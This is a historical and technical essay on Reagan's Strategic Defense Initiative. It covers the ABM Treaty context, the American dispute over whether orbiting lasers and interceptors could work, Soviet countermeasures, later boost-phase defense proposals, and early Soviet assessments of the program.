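# Soviet Assessments of the Strategic Defense Initiative and the Dispute over Whether It Could Work

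## What the Strategic Defense Initiative proposed

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly called Star Wars, was a United States research program on defense against ballistic missiles. President Ronald Reagan announced it in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, and the Defense Department set it up in 1984. Its researchers studied whether lasers, particle beams and high-speed interceptors, many of them in orbit, could destroy Soviet nuclear missiles and warheads in flight. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the program's organization and changed its priorities. The United States had deployed none of the space weapons by then, though it had spent $30.4 billion, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of Congress.

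### Deterrence and the ABM Treaty

In 1983 neither superpower could protect its cities from the other's missiles, and both had based their security on that fact. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. The weapons the victim can still launch afterwards are its retaliatory force. If each side's retaliatory force is large enough to ruin the attacker, neither gains by striking first, and the result is mutual deterrence.

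Much therefore depended on how many weapons would survive. The United States kept its long-range nuclear weapons in silos, on submarines and on bombers, and those in silos were the most vulnerable. In 1985 the Defense Department estimated that the Soviet Union's SS-18 missiles could destroy 80 percent of American Minuteman missiles, a figure that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment repeated in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985). Thousands of weapons on submarines and alerted bombers would have remained, though American analysts disagreed over whether that was enough.

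A missile defense disturbs this arrangement because a shield over one country's cities weakens the retaliation the other country is counting on. The obvious response is to build more warheads. By the time the two governments were negotiating over defenses, engineers had made this easier by putting several warheads on one missile and aiming each at a different target, a technology known as MIRV. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* describes the spiral that could follow, in which defenses push each side to deploy more missiles and warheads, and these create pressure for more defenses.

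The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. They stated in the preamble, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, that limiting missile defenses would help curb the race in offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war. The treaty allowed each side two defensive sites, restricted so that they could not grow into a nationwide defense. The Federation of American Scientists explains in *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that each country thereby left itself open to the other's retaliatory missiles.

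A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States opened a site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in October 1975 but shut it four months later, judging it too expensive to justify against Soviet missiles with multiple warheads. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defenses based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile land launchers. SDI relied on the treaty's permission for laboratory research.

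### The speech and the research program

In the part of his address published as *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan asked his listeners to imagine intercepting Soviet missiles before they landed, so that American security no longer rested on the threat of retaliation. He called on the scientists who had produced nuclear weapons to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete." *The Star Wars Speech* (*Air & Space Forces Magazine*, 2004) notes that about four-fifths of the address had nothing to do with missile defense.

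The passage is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Reagan expected the work to take years, "probably decades," and thought it might not succeed before the end of the century. He promised to keep the nuclear deterrent in the meantime and to respect the ABM Treaty. He also conceded that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look like an aggressive policy, and Soviet leaders made a similar objection almost at once. The next month, a presidential commission reported that current technology offered "no real promise" of defending the country against a massive attack in that century. Michael Krepon quotes this line in *SDI RIP* (2013), on the blog Arms Control Wonk.

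Reagan ordered two studies. The Fletcher study, on technology, recommended a broad research effort leading to a decision in the early 1990s on whether to develop a system. The other, on strategy, concluded that defenses could strengthen deterrence and that research would be a hedge in case the Soviet Union succeeded first. The program began in January 1984, and in April Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger chartered the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization to run it. Much of the work was already under way, and the new organization took over most of the Army's advanced missile defense research, many of the Pentagon's laser and particle-beam projects, and parts of an Air Force program for watching objects in space.

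In its *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985, Reagan Library), the Defense Department said SDI was meant to give a future president and Congress the technical knowledge to decide whether to deploy missile defenses. It insisted that SDI was not itself a deployment program.

### Four phases of flight

The Pentagon wanted several chances to intercept each missile, so its planners divided the missile's flight into phases and looked for sensors and weapons suited to each phase.

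The flight of a Soviet intercontinental missile begins with the boost phase, when its engines are burning and its warheads are still attached. The Pentagon's report put the length of this phase at 150 to 300 seconds. The exhaust is bright enough for infrared sensors on satellites to detect, and destroying the missile at this stage also eliminates every warhead and decoy on board. Because the phase is so short, a defense against a mass launch might have to destroy ten or more missiles per second.

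For this phase, SDI studied directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with a laser or particle beam. Some designs put the laser in orbit, while others kept it on the ground and reflected the beam off orbiting mirrors. SDI also studied neutral particle beams, which cannot penetrate the atmosphere, and directed-energy weapons powered by a nuclear explosion. The program also worked on two kinds of kinetic-energy weapons, which destroy a target by collision. These were homing rockets fired from satellites and electromagnetic guns.

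Once the engines burn out, a small maneuvering vehicle called the bus remains. During the post-boost phase, which lasts 10 to 300 seconds, the bus releases its warheads one after another, along with decoys. The boost-phase weapons could attack the bus too, but its small thrusters are much harder for sensors to detect than the booster's engines, and it becomes a less valuable target with each release.

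In the midcourse phase the warheads and decoys coast above the atmosphere for about 25 minutes. This gives the defense time, but it is difficult to tell the objects apart because in a vacuum a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. SDI planned experiments with space-based sensors that would track tens of thousands of objects, and it studied radar and laser imaging to sort them. Warheads are also hard to destroy with heat, because they are built to survive reentry. The program therefore put much of its midcourse effort into ground-launched interceptors that ram the warhead. In June 1984 the Army destroyed a target warhead this way outside the atmosphere in the Homing Overlay Experiment.

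The terminal phase is the last 20 to 50 seconds of a warhead's flight. Air resistance slows the lighter decoys and exposes them, and ground radar can then direct very fast interceptors at the remaining objects. To protect a city, the interceptors must strike high enough that a warhead exploding on interception does little damage below.

The Pentagon justified using all these layers partly with arithmetic. If three independent layers each miss 10 percent of their targets, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, get through, which is ten out of a hypothetical 10,000 warheads. But this result depends heavily on the layers being independent. If the boost-phase layer missed half its targets, fifty warheads would arrive even if the later layers worked as well as before. The later layers would probably do worse, because every missile that escapes the first layer can add 10 to 100 or more objects for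 them to handle.

### Cities, silos and uncertainty

People arguing about SDI often had different defenses in mind, and a defense that could usefully protect missile silos could still fail catastrophically to protect cities. For example, a defense might stop half of 2,000 incoming warheads at random. If the attacker had aimed two at each of 1,000 silos, and one warhead was enough to destroy a silo, about 250 silos would survive, leaving a substantial retaliatory force. If the attacker had aimed the same warheads at cities, 1,000 would get through.

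Complicating an attack is a more modest aim than reliably protecting silos or cities. The defender only has to leave the attacker unsure which warheads will arrive, and need not guarantee the safety of any particular target. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1985 that fairly well-understood technology might create this uncertainty about attacks on silos and command posts. It thought that reliably preventing the destruction of most silos would take major advances, and that substantially protecting cities would take still larger ones.

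American policy had already moved between these goals once. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a 17-site system to protect cities against a Chinese attack or an accidental Soviet launch. Two years later President Nixon kept the components, reassigned them to defend missile silos, and renamed the system Safeguard.

Reagan had spoken of protecting people, but by 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment could find no sign that SDI aimed to protect the population against a determined Soviet effort to penetrate the defenses. The administration's plan, as the office reconstructed it, was to develop defenses cheaper than the missiles needed to beat them, use that advantage to persuade Moscow to negotiate, and rely on deep cuts in offensive weapons for the remaining protection. In 1987 the Pentagon proposed a first system, Phase I, whose stated objectives were to frustrate the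 aims of a Soviet first strike, blunt later strikes and stop limited or accidental launches. In *Weapons in Space* (2024), the historian Aaron Bateman sees "seemingly contradictory" parts of Reagan's space and foreign policy in the program, according to a review in The Space Review.

### Budget and end

Congress never appropriated as much as the White House requested. For the first year, the Fletcher study recommended $2.4 billion, the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.4 billion. The Missile Defense Agency, which now does this work, lists the later amounts in *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*.

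| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The beam weapons that gave the program its nickname lost priority early. GAO found that annual spending on directed energy peaked at $827 million in fiscal 1988 and had dropped to $162 million by 1993. Phase I relied on interceptors instead. Its estimated cost fell from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion in November 1989, partly because of redesign and smaller quantities and partly because officials changed their cost models. The main redesign was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each able to find and attack a missile on its own.

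As the Soviet threat receded, President George H. W. Bush redirected the program in 1991 toward defense against limited missile strikes from any source. In May 1993 Secretary of Defense Les Aspin announced the "end of the Star Wars era," renamed the office the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and made defense against shorter-range missiles its priority. The ABM Treaty was still in force when SDI ended. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*.

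### Moscow in 1983

In the spring of 1983, Soviet leaders had only a speech from which to judge the American program. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, studied the papers of a senior Communist Party adviser on the defense industry for *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*. He found that neither the political leadership nor the military nor the defense industry yet grasped the program's scale, which is unsurprising, since it did not formally exist until 1984. Soviet leaders still condemned it immediately, charging that Washington was trying to deprive Soviet forces of the ability to retaliate after an American first strike.

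Soviet leaders were already worried about other American weapons. The United States had been modernizing its strategic forces since the late 1970s, and Moscow took this as an American attempt to get better at destroying Soviet missiles on the ground. The new weapons included the MX missile, which Washington decided in 1983 to install in existing silos. The United States was also about to station missiles in Europe that could, in theory, hit Soviet territory at very short notice. Podvig argues that these steps and the missile defense plan looked to Moscow like a coordinated effort to overturn the strategic balance.

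In August the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and suspended tests of its own antisatellite weapons. Podvig traces both moves mainly to earlier Soviet efforts and to a scientists' campaign against antisatellite weapons, rather than to Reagan. That fall the first new American missiles arrived in Europe and Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks. The two governments did not agree to resume them until November 1984.

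Unlike the missiles in Europe, which were finished weapons, SDI in its early years consisted of studies, experiments and contracts. Soviet leaders nevertheless attacked it at every opportunity, even as Soviet scientists pointed out that it would be expensive, difficult and probably open to countermeasures. In *The strategic offense initiative?* (2008), the historian Peter Westwick asks why they did not just let the Americans waste their money. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev raised a similar question in March 1986, asking his advisers whether they ought to be so afraid of SDI.

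Western analysts at the time offered several explanations for Soviet concern about SDI. Even a partial defense might tempt its owner to strike first, and the Americans had a record of making improbable technologies work. Soviet leaders also felt betrayed, because they had accepted American arguments for the ABM Treaty only to see the United States turn against those arguments, and they feared losing their hard-won standing as an equal. Westwick adds that they feared "space-strike weapons," the Soviet term for weapons based in space, including any that could attack targets on Earth.

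These explanations assume that Soviet leaders believed different things. The first two make sense only if the leaders thought some part of the defense might work. The explanations based on resentment and loss of status do not require that belief, and the one based on fear of space-strike weapons requires only that they believed a laser in orbit could hit the ground.

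## Whether it could work: the American technical dispute

In early 1984, American experts disagreed about whether missile defense could work. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, told a Washington audience that some fifty specialists had concluded after more than five months of work that it "probably could be done." The next month a panel of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that opposed the program, called an effective defense "unattainable." The physicist Robert Jastrow, who supported SDI, described the dispute in *Commentary* magazine that December. A copy of his article is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)* (2025).

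The optimists and the pessimists were partly answering different questions. The Pentagon had asked the Fletcher panel to plan a research program, so the panel mainly needed to know whether some law of physics ruled the project out. Jastrow read unclassified summaries of the government studies and reported that the experts saw no fundamental obstacle. The UCS panel asked whether a finished defense would protect the United States from an enemy trying to counter it. A person could consistently believe that a laser can destroy a missile, doubt that hundreds of lasers, sensors and computers would work together on first use, and be sure that the Soviet Union could redesign its missiles to get past them.

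The Office of Technology Assessment hired the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, to examine the beam weapons. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) designed hypothetical defenses from well-known physics and worked out how the Soviet Union might beat them. He had full access to classified studies but found he could explain the subject adequately without revealing their contents. He warned readers not to attach significance to his precise numbers, since most of the technology existed only on paper.

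### What an orbiting laser needs

Carter's first example was a chemical laser that destroys a missile by burning through its skin. He estimated that a solid-fuel missile, built with some care, could absorb about 10 kilojoules per square centimeter before it failed. The Soviet Union's existing large liquid-fuel missiles might fail at one kilojoule or less. The laser has to deliver this energy from thousands of kilometers away before the missile's engines burn out.

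Distance matters because every beam spreads. Even perfect optics leave a minimum angle of spread. To find it in radians, divide the light's wavelength by the mirror's diameter and multiply by about 1.2. Two relations follow:

spot diameter = 1.2 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter

time on target = energy needed per unit area × spot area ÷ laser power

Carter assumed a 20-megawatt laser with a wavelength of 2.7 millionths of a meter and a mirror 10 meters across. At 4,000 kilometers the beam makes a spot 1.3 meters wide and delivers 1.5 kilowatts to each square centimeter, so 10 kilojoules per square centimeter takes 6.6 seconds. At 2,000 kilometers the spot has a quarter of the area, so the time drops to 1.7 seconds. Doubling the mirror's diameter saves as much time as quadrupling the laser's power.

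The laser must also hit its target. Light takes about a hundredth of a second to cross these distances, and the missile moves about 50 meters in that time, so the beam has to lead it. The beam then has to stay on one patch of the missile's skin while the missile travels several kilometers. Infrared sensors can easily detect the exhaust plume, but the plume is larger than the laser's spot, and the missile's body is somewhere near one end of it. Carter concluded that each station would need a second, weaker laser to illuminate the body and a telescope to pick up the reflection.

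### Counting the satellites

Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes and cannot hover over Soviet missile fields. Most of a constellation is therefore somewhere else when an attack begins. Engineers call the total number of satellites divided by the number in range the absentee ratio, and it multiplies the cost of everything in orbit:

satellites needed = missiles × seconds per kill ÷ usable seconds × absentee ratio

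In an illustrative case that describes no actual design, 1,000 missiles rise at once, the defense has 200 usable seconds, and each kill takes 5 seconds. One satellite can destroy 40 missiles, so 25 satellites must be in range. If only one satellite in 10 to 20 is in range at a time, the constellation needs 250 to 500. If faster-burning engines cut the usable time to 50 seconds, each satellite can destroy only 10 missiles, so 100 satellites must be in range and the constellation needs 1,000 to 2,000.

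Carter did the same calculation for the 1,400 land-based missiles the Soviet Union had in 1984, but assumed future ones would burn for three minutes, like the American MX. The defense would lose the first 30 seconds to confirming the attack and waiting for the missiles to climb. In the remaining 150 seconds, at 1.7 seconds per kill, one laser could destroy at most 90 missiles. About 15 lasers would have to be in range, which meant 160 in orbit, given an absentee ratio of almost 11. He then changed one assumption at a time.

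| Assumption changed | Laser stations needed |
|---|---|
| None (1,400 missiles burning like the MX) | 160 |
| Twice as many missiles | 320 |
| All missiles based in one region | 500 |
| Missiles six times harder to burn through | 960 |
| Fast-burning missiles | 800–1,600 |
| Slow-burning missiles like the SS-18 | 90 |
| Lasers 100 times brighter | 20–30 |

The UCS panel first estimated that a defense would need 2,400 laser satellites. Its opponents focused on that number because much of the argument about cost depended on it. Jastrow accepted a figure of a billion dollars or more per satellite, which would put the cost of 2,400 in the trillions. He checked the geometry by rotating a piece of celluloid over a polar map and found that 200 would be enough. Physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had computer studies showing that 90 could be enough, or perhaps 45 in lower orbits. According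 to Jastrow, all these estimates assumed nearly the same laser, with 20 or 25 megawatts of power and a 30-foot mirror.

The UCS scientists twice lowered their estimate of the number of satellites needed. A spokesman told a congressional committee that the right figure was 800, because the panel had placed all the Soviet missiles in one spot, where fewer satellites could reach them, when they were spread along a 5,000-mile arc. The group's book, *The Fallacy of Star Wars*, lowered the estimate to 300 after its experts allowed for some satellites being closer to their targets than they had assumed. Jastrow complained that the group never told the press or Congress how much these corrections helped the president's case.

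Jastrow was a partisan, but an error that required a correction from 2,400 to 300 is hard to excuse. The correction did not settle much about feasibility, though. The remaining gap, between 90 and 300, is much smaller than the range in Carter's table, where the figures depend mostly on what the Soviet Union builds. Carter's figure for slow-burning missiles is 90, the same as Livermore's, so part of the apparent dispute over orbits may have been a disagreement about which missiles to expect.

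A second dispute concerned how many satellites the United States would need if the Soviet Union built more missiles. Carter assumed that if Moscow doubled its missiles, Washington would have to double its satellites. Theorists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found that the number of satellites rises only with the square root of the number of missiles. A denser constellation puts each satellite closer to its targets, and the time needed for each kill is proportional to the square of the distance. Doubling the number of satellites therefore also doubles the rate at which each one kills, so the constellation can deal with four times as many missiles.

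Jastrow thought this would bankrupt an attacker. If 100 satellites could stop 80 percent of 1,400 missiles, Moscow would have to build more than 5,000 additional missiles to get as many through as before. He estimated that the United States could respond with only 100 more satellites, though the square-root rule gives about 124. But the rule holds only if the missiles are spread out. If Moscow put the new ones in a single region, most of the new satellites would be too far away to help, and the number required would again grow roughly in proportion to the number of missiles. The rule also leaves out the time a laser takes to swing from one target to the next.

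### How far away the components were

All of these calculations assumed the defense had a laser that nobody had built. The American Physical Society (APS) convened a study group to find out how far away such weapons were. Its members came from universities, industry and military laboratories, including Sandia and the Air Force Weapons Laboratory. *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, published in 1987 by Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and their colleagues, compared what each device had achieved with what missile defense required.

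| Weapon | Achieved by 1987 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride chemical laser | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 100-fold in power |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000-fold in power |
| Excimer laser (pulses of ultraviolet light) | Pulses of about 10 kilojoules | At least 10,000-fold in pulse energy |
| Free-electron laser (light from an electron beam) | Peaks of about 1 megawatt at a wavelength of 1 micrometer | An average of at least 1 gigawatt, with some of the physics still unverified |
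| Neutral particle beam | The particle energies needed, at about a hundredth of the current | 100-fold in voltage and operating time for accelerators with enough current |
| Electron beam guided by a laser | 95 meters of travel | Over 1,000 kilometers of travel, and at least 1,000-fold in average power |

The gap was smallest for the chemical laser. A hundredfold increase from 200 kilowatts would give 20 megawatts, the power Carter had assumed. But physicists considered chemical lasers less promising than the newer types because their long wavelengths require very large mirrors. The group also warned that the laser design that had produced 200 kilowatts would be hard to enlarge. X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions attracted a lot of publicity but were still a research project of uncertain military value.

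The supporting equipment was immature too. A large enough mirror would need 10,000 to 100,000 small actuators to keep it in shape, but manufacturers could supply control systems for only several hundred. Each orbiting station would use 100 to 700 kilowatts just to cool its mirrors, run its radars and stay pointed the right way. Bloembergen and colleagues thought this would take a nuclear reactor on every station, or perhaps a hundred or more reactors in orbit. An electrically powered weapon would need about a gigawatt while firing, and a station generating that from chemical fuel would burn more than five tons a minute.

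The group found that there was too little information to decide whether beam weapons were possible, and that researchers would need at least ten years of intensive work, even if all went well, before anyone could make an informed decision. Supporters could read this as an argument for the research program much more easily than as an argument for planning a deployment.

The APS study applies less to the system the Pentagon was proposing by then, because the group had concentrated on beams, while the SDI Organization had shifted its near-term plans to interceptors that destroy missiles by collision. George Pake, who headed the committee that reviewed the study, pointed this out when he sent it to the society's council. A Livermore study soon cast doubt on how well space-based interceptors would work, according to a press clipping in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (2025). John Pike of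 the Federation of American Scientists, who opposed SDI, welcomed the result but noted that Livermore worked on lasers and had "an institutional interest" in criticizing the competing weapon.

### From components to a system

Building a working interceptor did little to settle whether a missile defense could work. American engineers had shown by the early 1960s that one missile could intercept another's warhead, but Carter observed that experts twenty years later still considered defenses built on this ability relatively inefficient. The hard problems had shifted to the radars, the computers and the protection of both. When an Army interceptor collided with a test warhead in June 1984, it demonstrated better aim but did not solve those problems.

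The layers of a defense also depend on one another, which the Pentagon's arithmetic in the previous section tended to obscure. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that the Soviet Union could launch half a million or more warheads and decoys with the missiles it already had. A boost-phase defense that stopped 80 percent of the missiles would still leave at least 100,000 objects for the midcourse layer. If that layer could track only, say, 50,000, its performance would collapse rather than decline gradually.

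The longest argument was about software. Carter noted that nobody could test the whole defense under realistic wartime conditions. British and German air defenses in the Second World War improved with each raid until they were destroying several percent of the attacking bombers each time, but a missile defense would have to work almost perfectly on its first day. It would probably also have to switch itself on, because people would have at most a minute to decide whether to do so.

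David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an SDI advisory panel on computing in 1985 and turned this worry into a general argument. An engineer who tests a bridge under several loads can infer how it will behave under the loads in between, because a small change in load produces a small change in stress. But a tiny change in input can send a program down an untested path, and a large program has too many paths to test them all. Programmers make large programs dependable by using them and fixing the failures that appear. For SDI, the only realistic trial was a nuclear war, against missiles and decoys whose behavior the Soviets would do their best to hide. Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting the software, though he did not claim that it was certain to fail.

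The panel that Parnas had left, known as the Eastport group, issued its report at the end of 1985. The remaining members agreed that a tightly centralized defense would require unmanageable software, and they blamed earlier planners for designing the weapons first and leaving the programming for later. They proposed loosely coordinated groups of sensors and weapons, each able to fight mostly on its own. Each group would need a simpler program, and a failure in one would not bring down the others. Engineers could test the groups separately and infer the performance of the whole system from the results.

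This answered the complaint about size better than the complaint about trust, because inferring the whole system's reliability from that of its parts requires the groups to fail independently. Copies of one program contain the same mistakes, and a Soviet trick that fools one group is likely to fool the rest. Independence also has drawbacks, since groups that share little information will waste shots on the same targets and have fewer views from which to pick out decoys. The Office of Technology Assessment took a view closer to Parnas's in *SDI* (1988), judging that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure the first time the system fought a real war.

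### An enemy who adapts

Critics and supporters agreed that the Soviet Union would modify its missiles during the twenty years a defense would take to build, but disagreed about how much the changes would cost and how well they would work.

Critics emphasized fast-burn boosters most, meaning missiles whose engines burn out early. The engines of the liquid-fuel SS-18 burned for five minutes and shut off at 300 to 400 kilometers. According to studies for the Defense Department that Carter cites, a missile about the size of the MX could finish its burn in less than a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometers, if its designers gave up 25 percent of the payload. The shorter burn would multiply the number of lasers required. The missile would also finish its burn inside the atmosphere, where neutral particle beams cannot reach it.

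It would also defeat the orbiting rockets that SDI later favored. An interceptor 400 kilometers up would have about 50 seconds to reach a missile at 100 kilometers. It would have to average 6 kilometers per second, and at that speed it could reach only a missile directly below. Making the interceptors faster is a poor solution because their weight grows exponentially with their speed. Carter calculated that an idealized 10-kilometer-per-second interceptor would weigh 420 kilograms and that a full constellation of them would take more than 200 space shuttle launches. He was especially critical of High Frontier, a private proposal for 432 satellites carrying much slower interceptors. He found that these could barely cover the SS-18 fields and could not catch an MX-type missile.

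Decoys are a bigger problem after the boost phase than during it. In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (1984), Bethe, Garwin and colleagues described a missile that releases 100 empty balloons of aluminized plastic, weighing 10 kilograms in total, and hides its warheads inside identical balloons. In the boost phase, a convincing decoy must itself be a rocket, because it has to burn like a real missile. But it needs no warhead, precise guidance or underground silo, so it is cheaper than the missile it imitates.

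Moscow could also protect the missiles. Carter estimated that spinning a missile triples the time a laser needs to burn through its skin, because no part of the skin stays in the beam. A coating that burns away can triple that time again, but covering an MX would add well over 1,000 kilograms and displace several warheads. Westwick notes that Soviet scientists also suggested decoys, fast-burn boosters and spinning.

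A more direct approach was to attack the satellites. Their orbits are predictable, and the attacker only has to open a hole in the constellation above its own missile fields, at a time of its choosing. Bloembergen and colleagues pointed out that a beam weapon too weak to stop missiles might be strong enough to attack satellites, because it could fire from closer range, for longer, and at mirrors and sensors more delicate than a missile's skin. They called the survival of space-based equipment "highly questionable." Each advance in lasers that helps the defense can therefore also help an attack on it.

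Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, turned these concerns into a policy test in a February 1985 speech. A defense worth deploying had to be survivable, or it would tempt the enemy to attack it first. It also had to be cheaper to expand than the offense, or the enemy would simply build more missiles. This second condition, which became known as cost-effectiveness at the margin, compares the cost of the next increment on each side, regardless of what the first satellite costs or whether the country can afford the program.

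A year earlier, Carter had worked through a similar case, in which the Soviet Union adds 1,000 small single-warhead missiles in one region at a cost of $10 billion to $20 billion. Each American laser in range can destroy 120 of them, but 32 must be in orbit for each one in range, so the United States has to add about 270. At Jastrow's figure of $1 billion per satellite, that costs $270 billion. The exact figures mean little because the satellites were so speculative, but the defense would have to cut its costs by more than a factor of ten just to break even. The calculation also assumes a laser 100 times more powerful than any the APS group could identify three years later.

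### The supporters' best case

Supporters had serious replies to many of these points. Jaime Huber of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, collected a number of them in *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* (1985). Huber argued that critics treated each Soviet countermeasure as free and effective when it was usually neither. Spinning a missile does nothing against an interceptor that arrives at up to 20,000 miles per hour, or against a laser that destroys it with a single pulse. A heat-resistant coating gives little protection from shock. Concentrating the missiles in one region would require building almost all new bases.

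Huber also argued that a weak laser pulse could distinguish the balloons, because it would push an empty one further than one with a heavy warhead inside, and computers would have 20 minutes to detect the difference. He said the United States could protect the satellites by deploying 2,000 small ones in place of 50 huge ones, hiding some in remote orbits, and driving others with ion engines along paths that no attacker could predict.

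These arguments are stronger when the defense has several layers. Carter, a skeptic, conceded that layering strongly favors the defender, because the attacker needs countermeasures against every layer, and they must all work together. A fast-burn missile, for example, can escape the lasers by finishing its burn early, but at 90 kilometers the air is still too thick to release light decoys or aim warheads very accurately, so the missile needs another 10 to 15 seconds of exposed flight to prepare for the next layer. Carter thought the attacker could reduce this risk by spreading the warheads among several small carriers.

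Supporters also rejected the critics' standard. Weinberger had invited it by telling a television interviewer, days after Reagan's speech, that the aim was a defense "thoroughly reliable and total." Garwin and Pike quoted the remark against him in *History and current debate*. Most technical advocates set a lower goal. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* (1984) promised weapons that could stop "a substantial portion" of an attack. Huber argued that even a fairly inefficient defense would deter Moscow, because its generals could not be sure of hitting any particular target. Carter agreed that attackers tend to overestimate a defense, and that this tendency was probably vital to the defense's deterrent value.

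Some analysts saw a reason to go ahead even if Moscow responded. They hoped SDI would push the Soviet Union away from large missiles with many warheads and toward small ones with a single warhead, which are less tempting to strike first. In their view, the defense would have been worth the money even if the Soviet Union defeated it by rebuilding its arsenal. Supporters could also point to earlier skeptics who had been embarrassed. Weinberger liked to recall Admiral William Leahy, who had assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

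Carter objected that the atomic bomb is a poor comparison because uranium, unlike an adversary, does not adapt to defeat a design. The same objection applies to the moon landings, another favorite example. The argument from uncertainty is much better, but it supports a different weapon. Carter reported general agreement that ground-based terminal defenses alone could force an attacker to use between two and eight warheads on each defended target. If the goal was to make a Soviet planner less confident of destroying American silos, older and better-understood interceptors might achieve it. The case for lasers in orbit rested on the more ambitious goals, for which the evidence was weakest.

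The evidence was strongly against a defense being able to protect cities. Carter generously counted a defense as nearly perfect if it let through no more than 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal, though five megatons exploding over the ten largest American cities could kill several million people. He judged the chance of meeting even this standard too remote to guide national policy. Supporters of the initiative attacked him for this conclusion, and the Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* reports that Senator Orrin Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review the office's operations. But the office's larger study in 1985 was similarly pessimistic about protecting cities.

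### Boost-phase defense since SDI

The United States never built a boost-phase defense in space, and later proposals have mostly replaced lasers with interceptors. They have also assumed a far weaker enemy. *Space Based Interceptor Scaling*, a later technical paper on the supporters' side, estimates that about 150 interceptors built with current technology could defend against intercontinental missiles from a "rogue" state. Faster-accelerating interceptors could cut that number to about a third, but each would be heavier and cost more.

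Other estimates are much higher. A 2012 National Academies study estimated that an "austere" system to counter a few North Korean missiles would cost $300 billion, ten times as much as any ground-based alternative. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs* cites this figure and explains that the absentee problem is the main cause of the high cost. To keep one interceptor within reach of a launch site at all times, the defender needs many others in orbit. Several technical studies have found that defending against even a few missiles would take hundreds or thousands of satellites.

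The American Physical Society returned to the subject in February 2025. This time the study group included scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore as well as a physicist from the UCS, institutions that had been on opposite sides of the satellite dispute in 1984. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego et al., 2025) considered an attack by a small number of relatively unsophisticated North Korean missiles and found that a reliable defense against even that threat remained a daunting challenge.

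By then President Trump had ordered a much larger system, since named Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit. Lamb and Grego (2025), the group's chair and one of its co-chairs, responded that July in *Golden Dome*, calling a comprehensive system of this kind "almost certainly technically infeasible." They added that the United States had spent almost $500 billion on ballistic missile defense over 70 years without demonstrating that any of its systems could intercept even one intercontinental warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack.

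That judgment concerns a comprehensive shield, and a limited one has to be assessed separately. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models the size of the constellation needed against a particular adversary, using the burn time of its missiles, the number it launches together and the area it launches them from. Carter's 1984 table varied the same three factors. The number launched together matters even more for interceptors than it did for lasers, because each interceptor can be used only once, while a laser can fire again. Doubling a salvo from a single launch site therefore roughly doubles the number of interceptors the defender must keep in orbit.

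## How Soviet scientists and officials judged its feasibility

Soviet leaders condemned SDI before their own experts had assessed it. Yuri Andropov, the general secretary, responded in the newspaper *Pravda* on 27 March 1983, four days after Reagan's speech. FitzGerald (1987), in *Soviet Views on SDI*, quotes him calling the plan a bid to disarm the Soviet Union. This charge concerned American intentions and did not address the engineering.

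Podvig concludes from the internal documents he studied that the Soviet military and defense industry did not specifically consider SDI in their secret assessments until about 1985. Part of his evidence is the third-quarter 1983 agenda of the Military Industrial Commission, the government body that supervised weapons production. It lists about 20 meetings, and Podvig could not link any of them to the American proposal.

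### The Velikhov commission

Shortly after the American announcement, the Military Industrial Commission appointed a group of scientists, officers and defense-industry officials to find out how far directed-energy weapons had advanced. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, chaired the group. Its main conclusion, according to Podvig, was that even prototypes of these weapons were unlikely to be deployed before about 2000.

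This early start is compatible with Podvig's date of 1985 because the commission was judging a technology. The military and industry later took up the separate task of working out how an American defense would affect Soviet missile forces.

The commission evidently gave SDI a low probability of working as claimed before 2000, though Podvig reports no number. Its conclusion left open whether the system could work after that. Reagan, too, had said that the work might not succeed before the end of the century.

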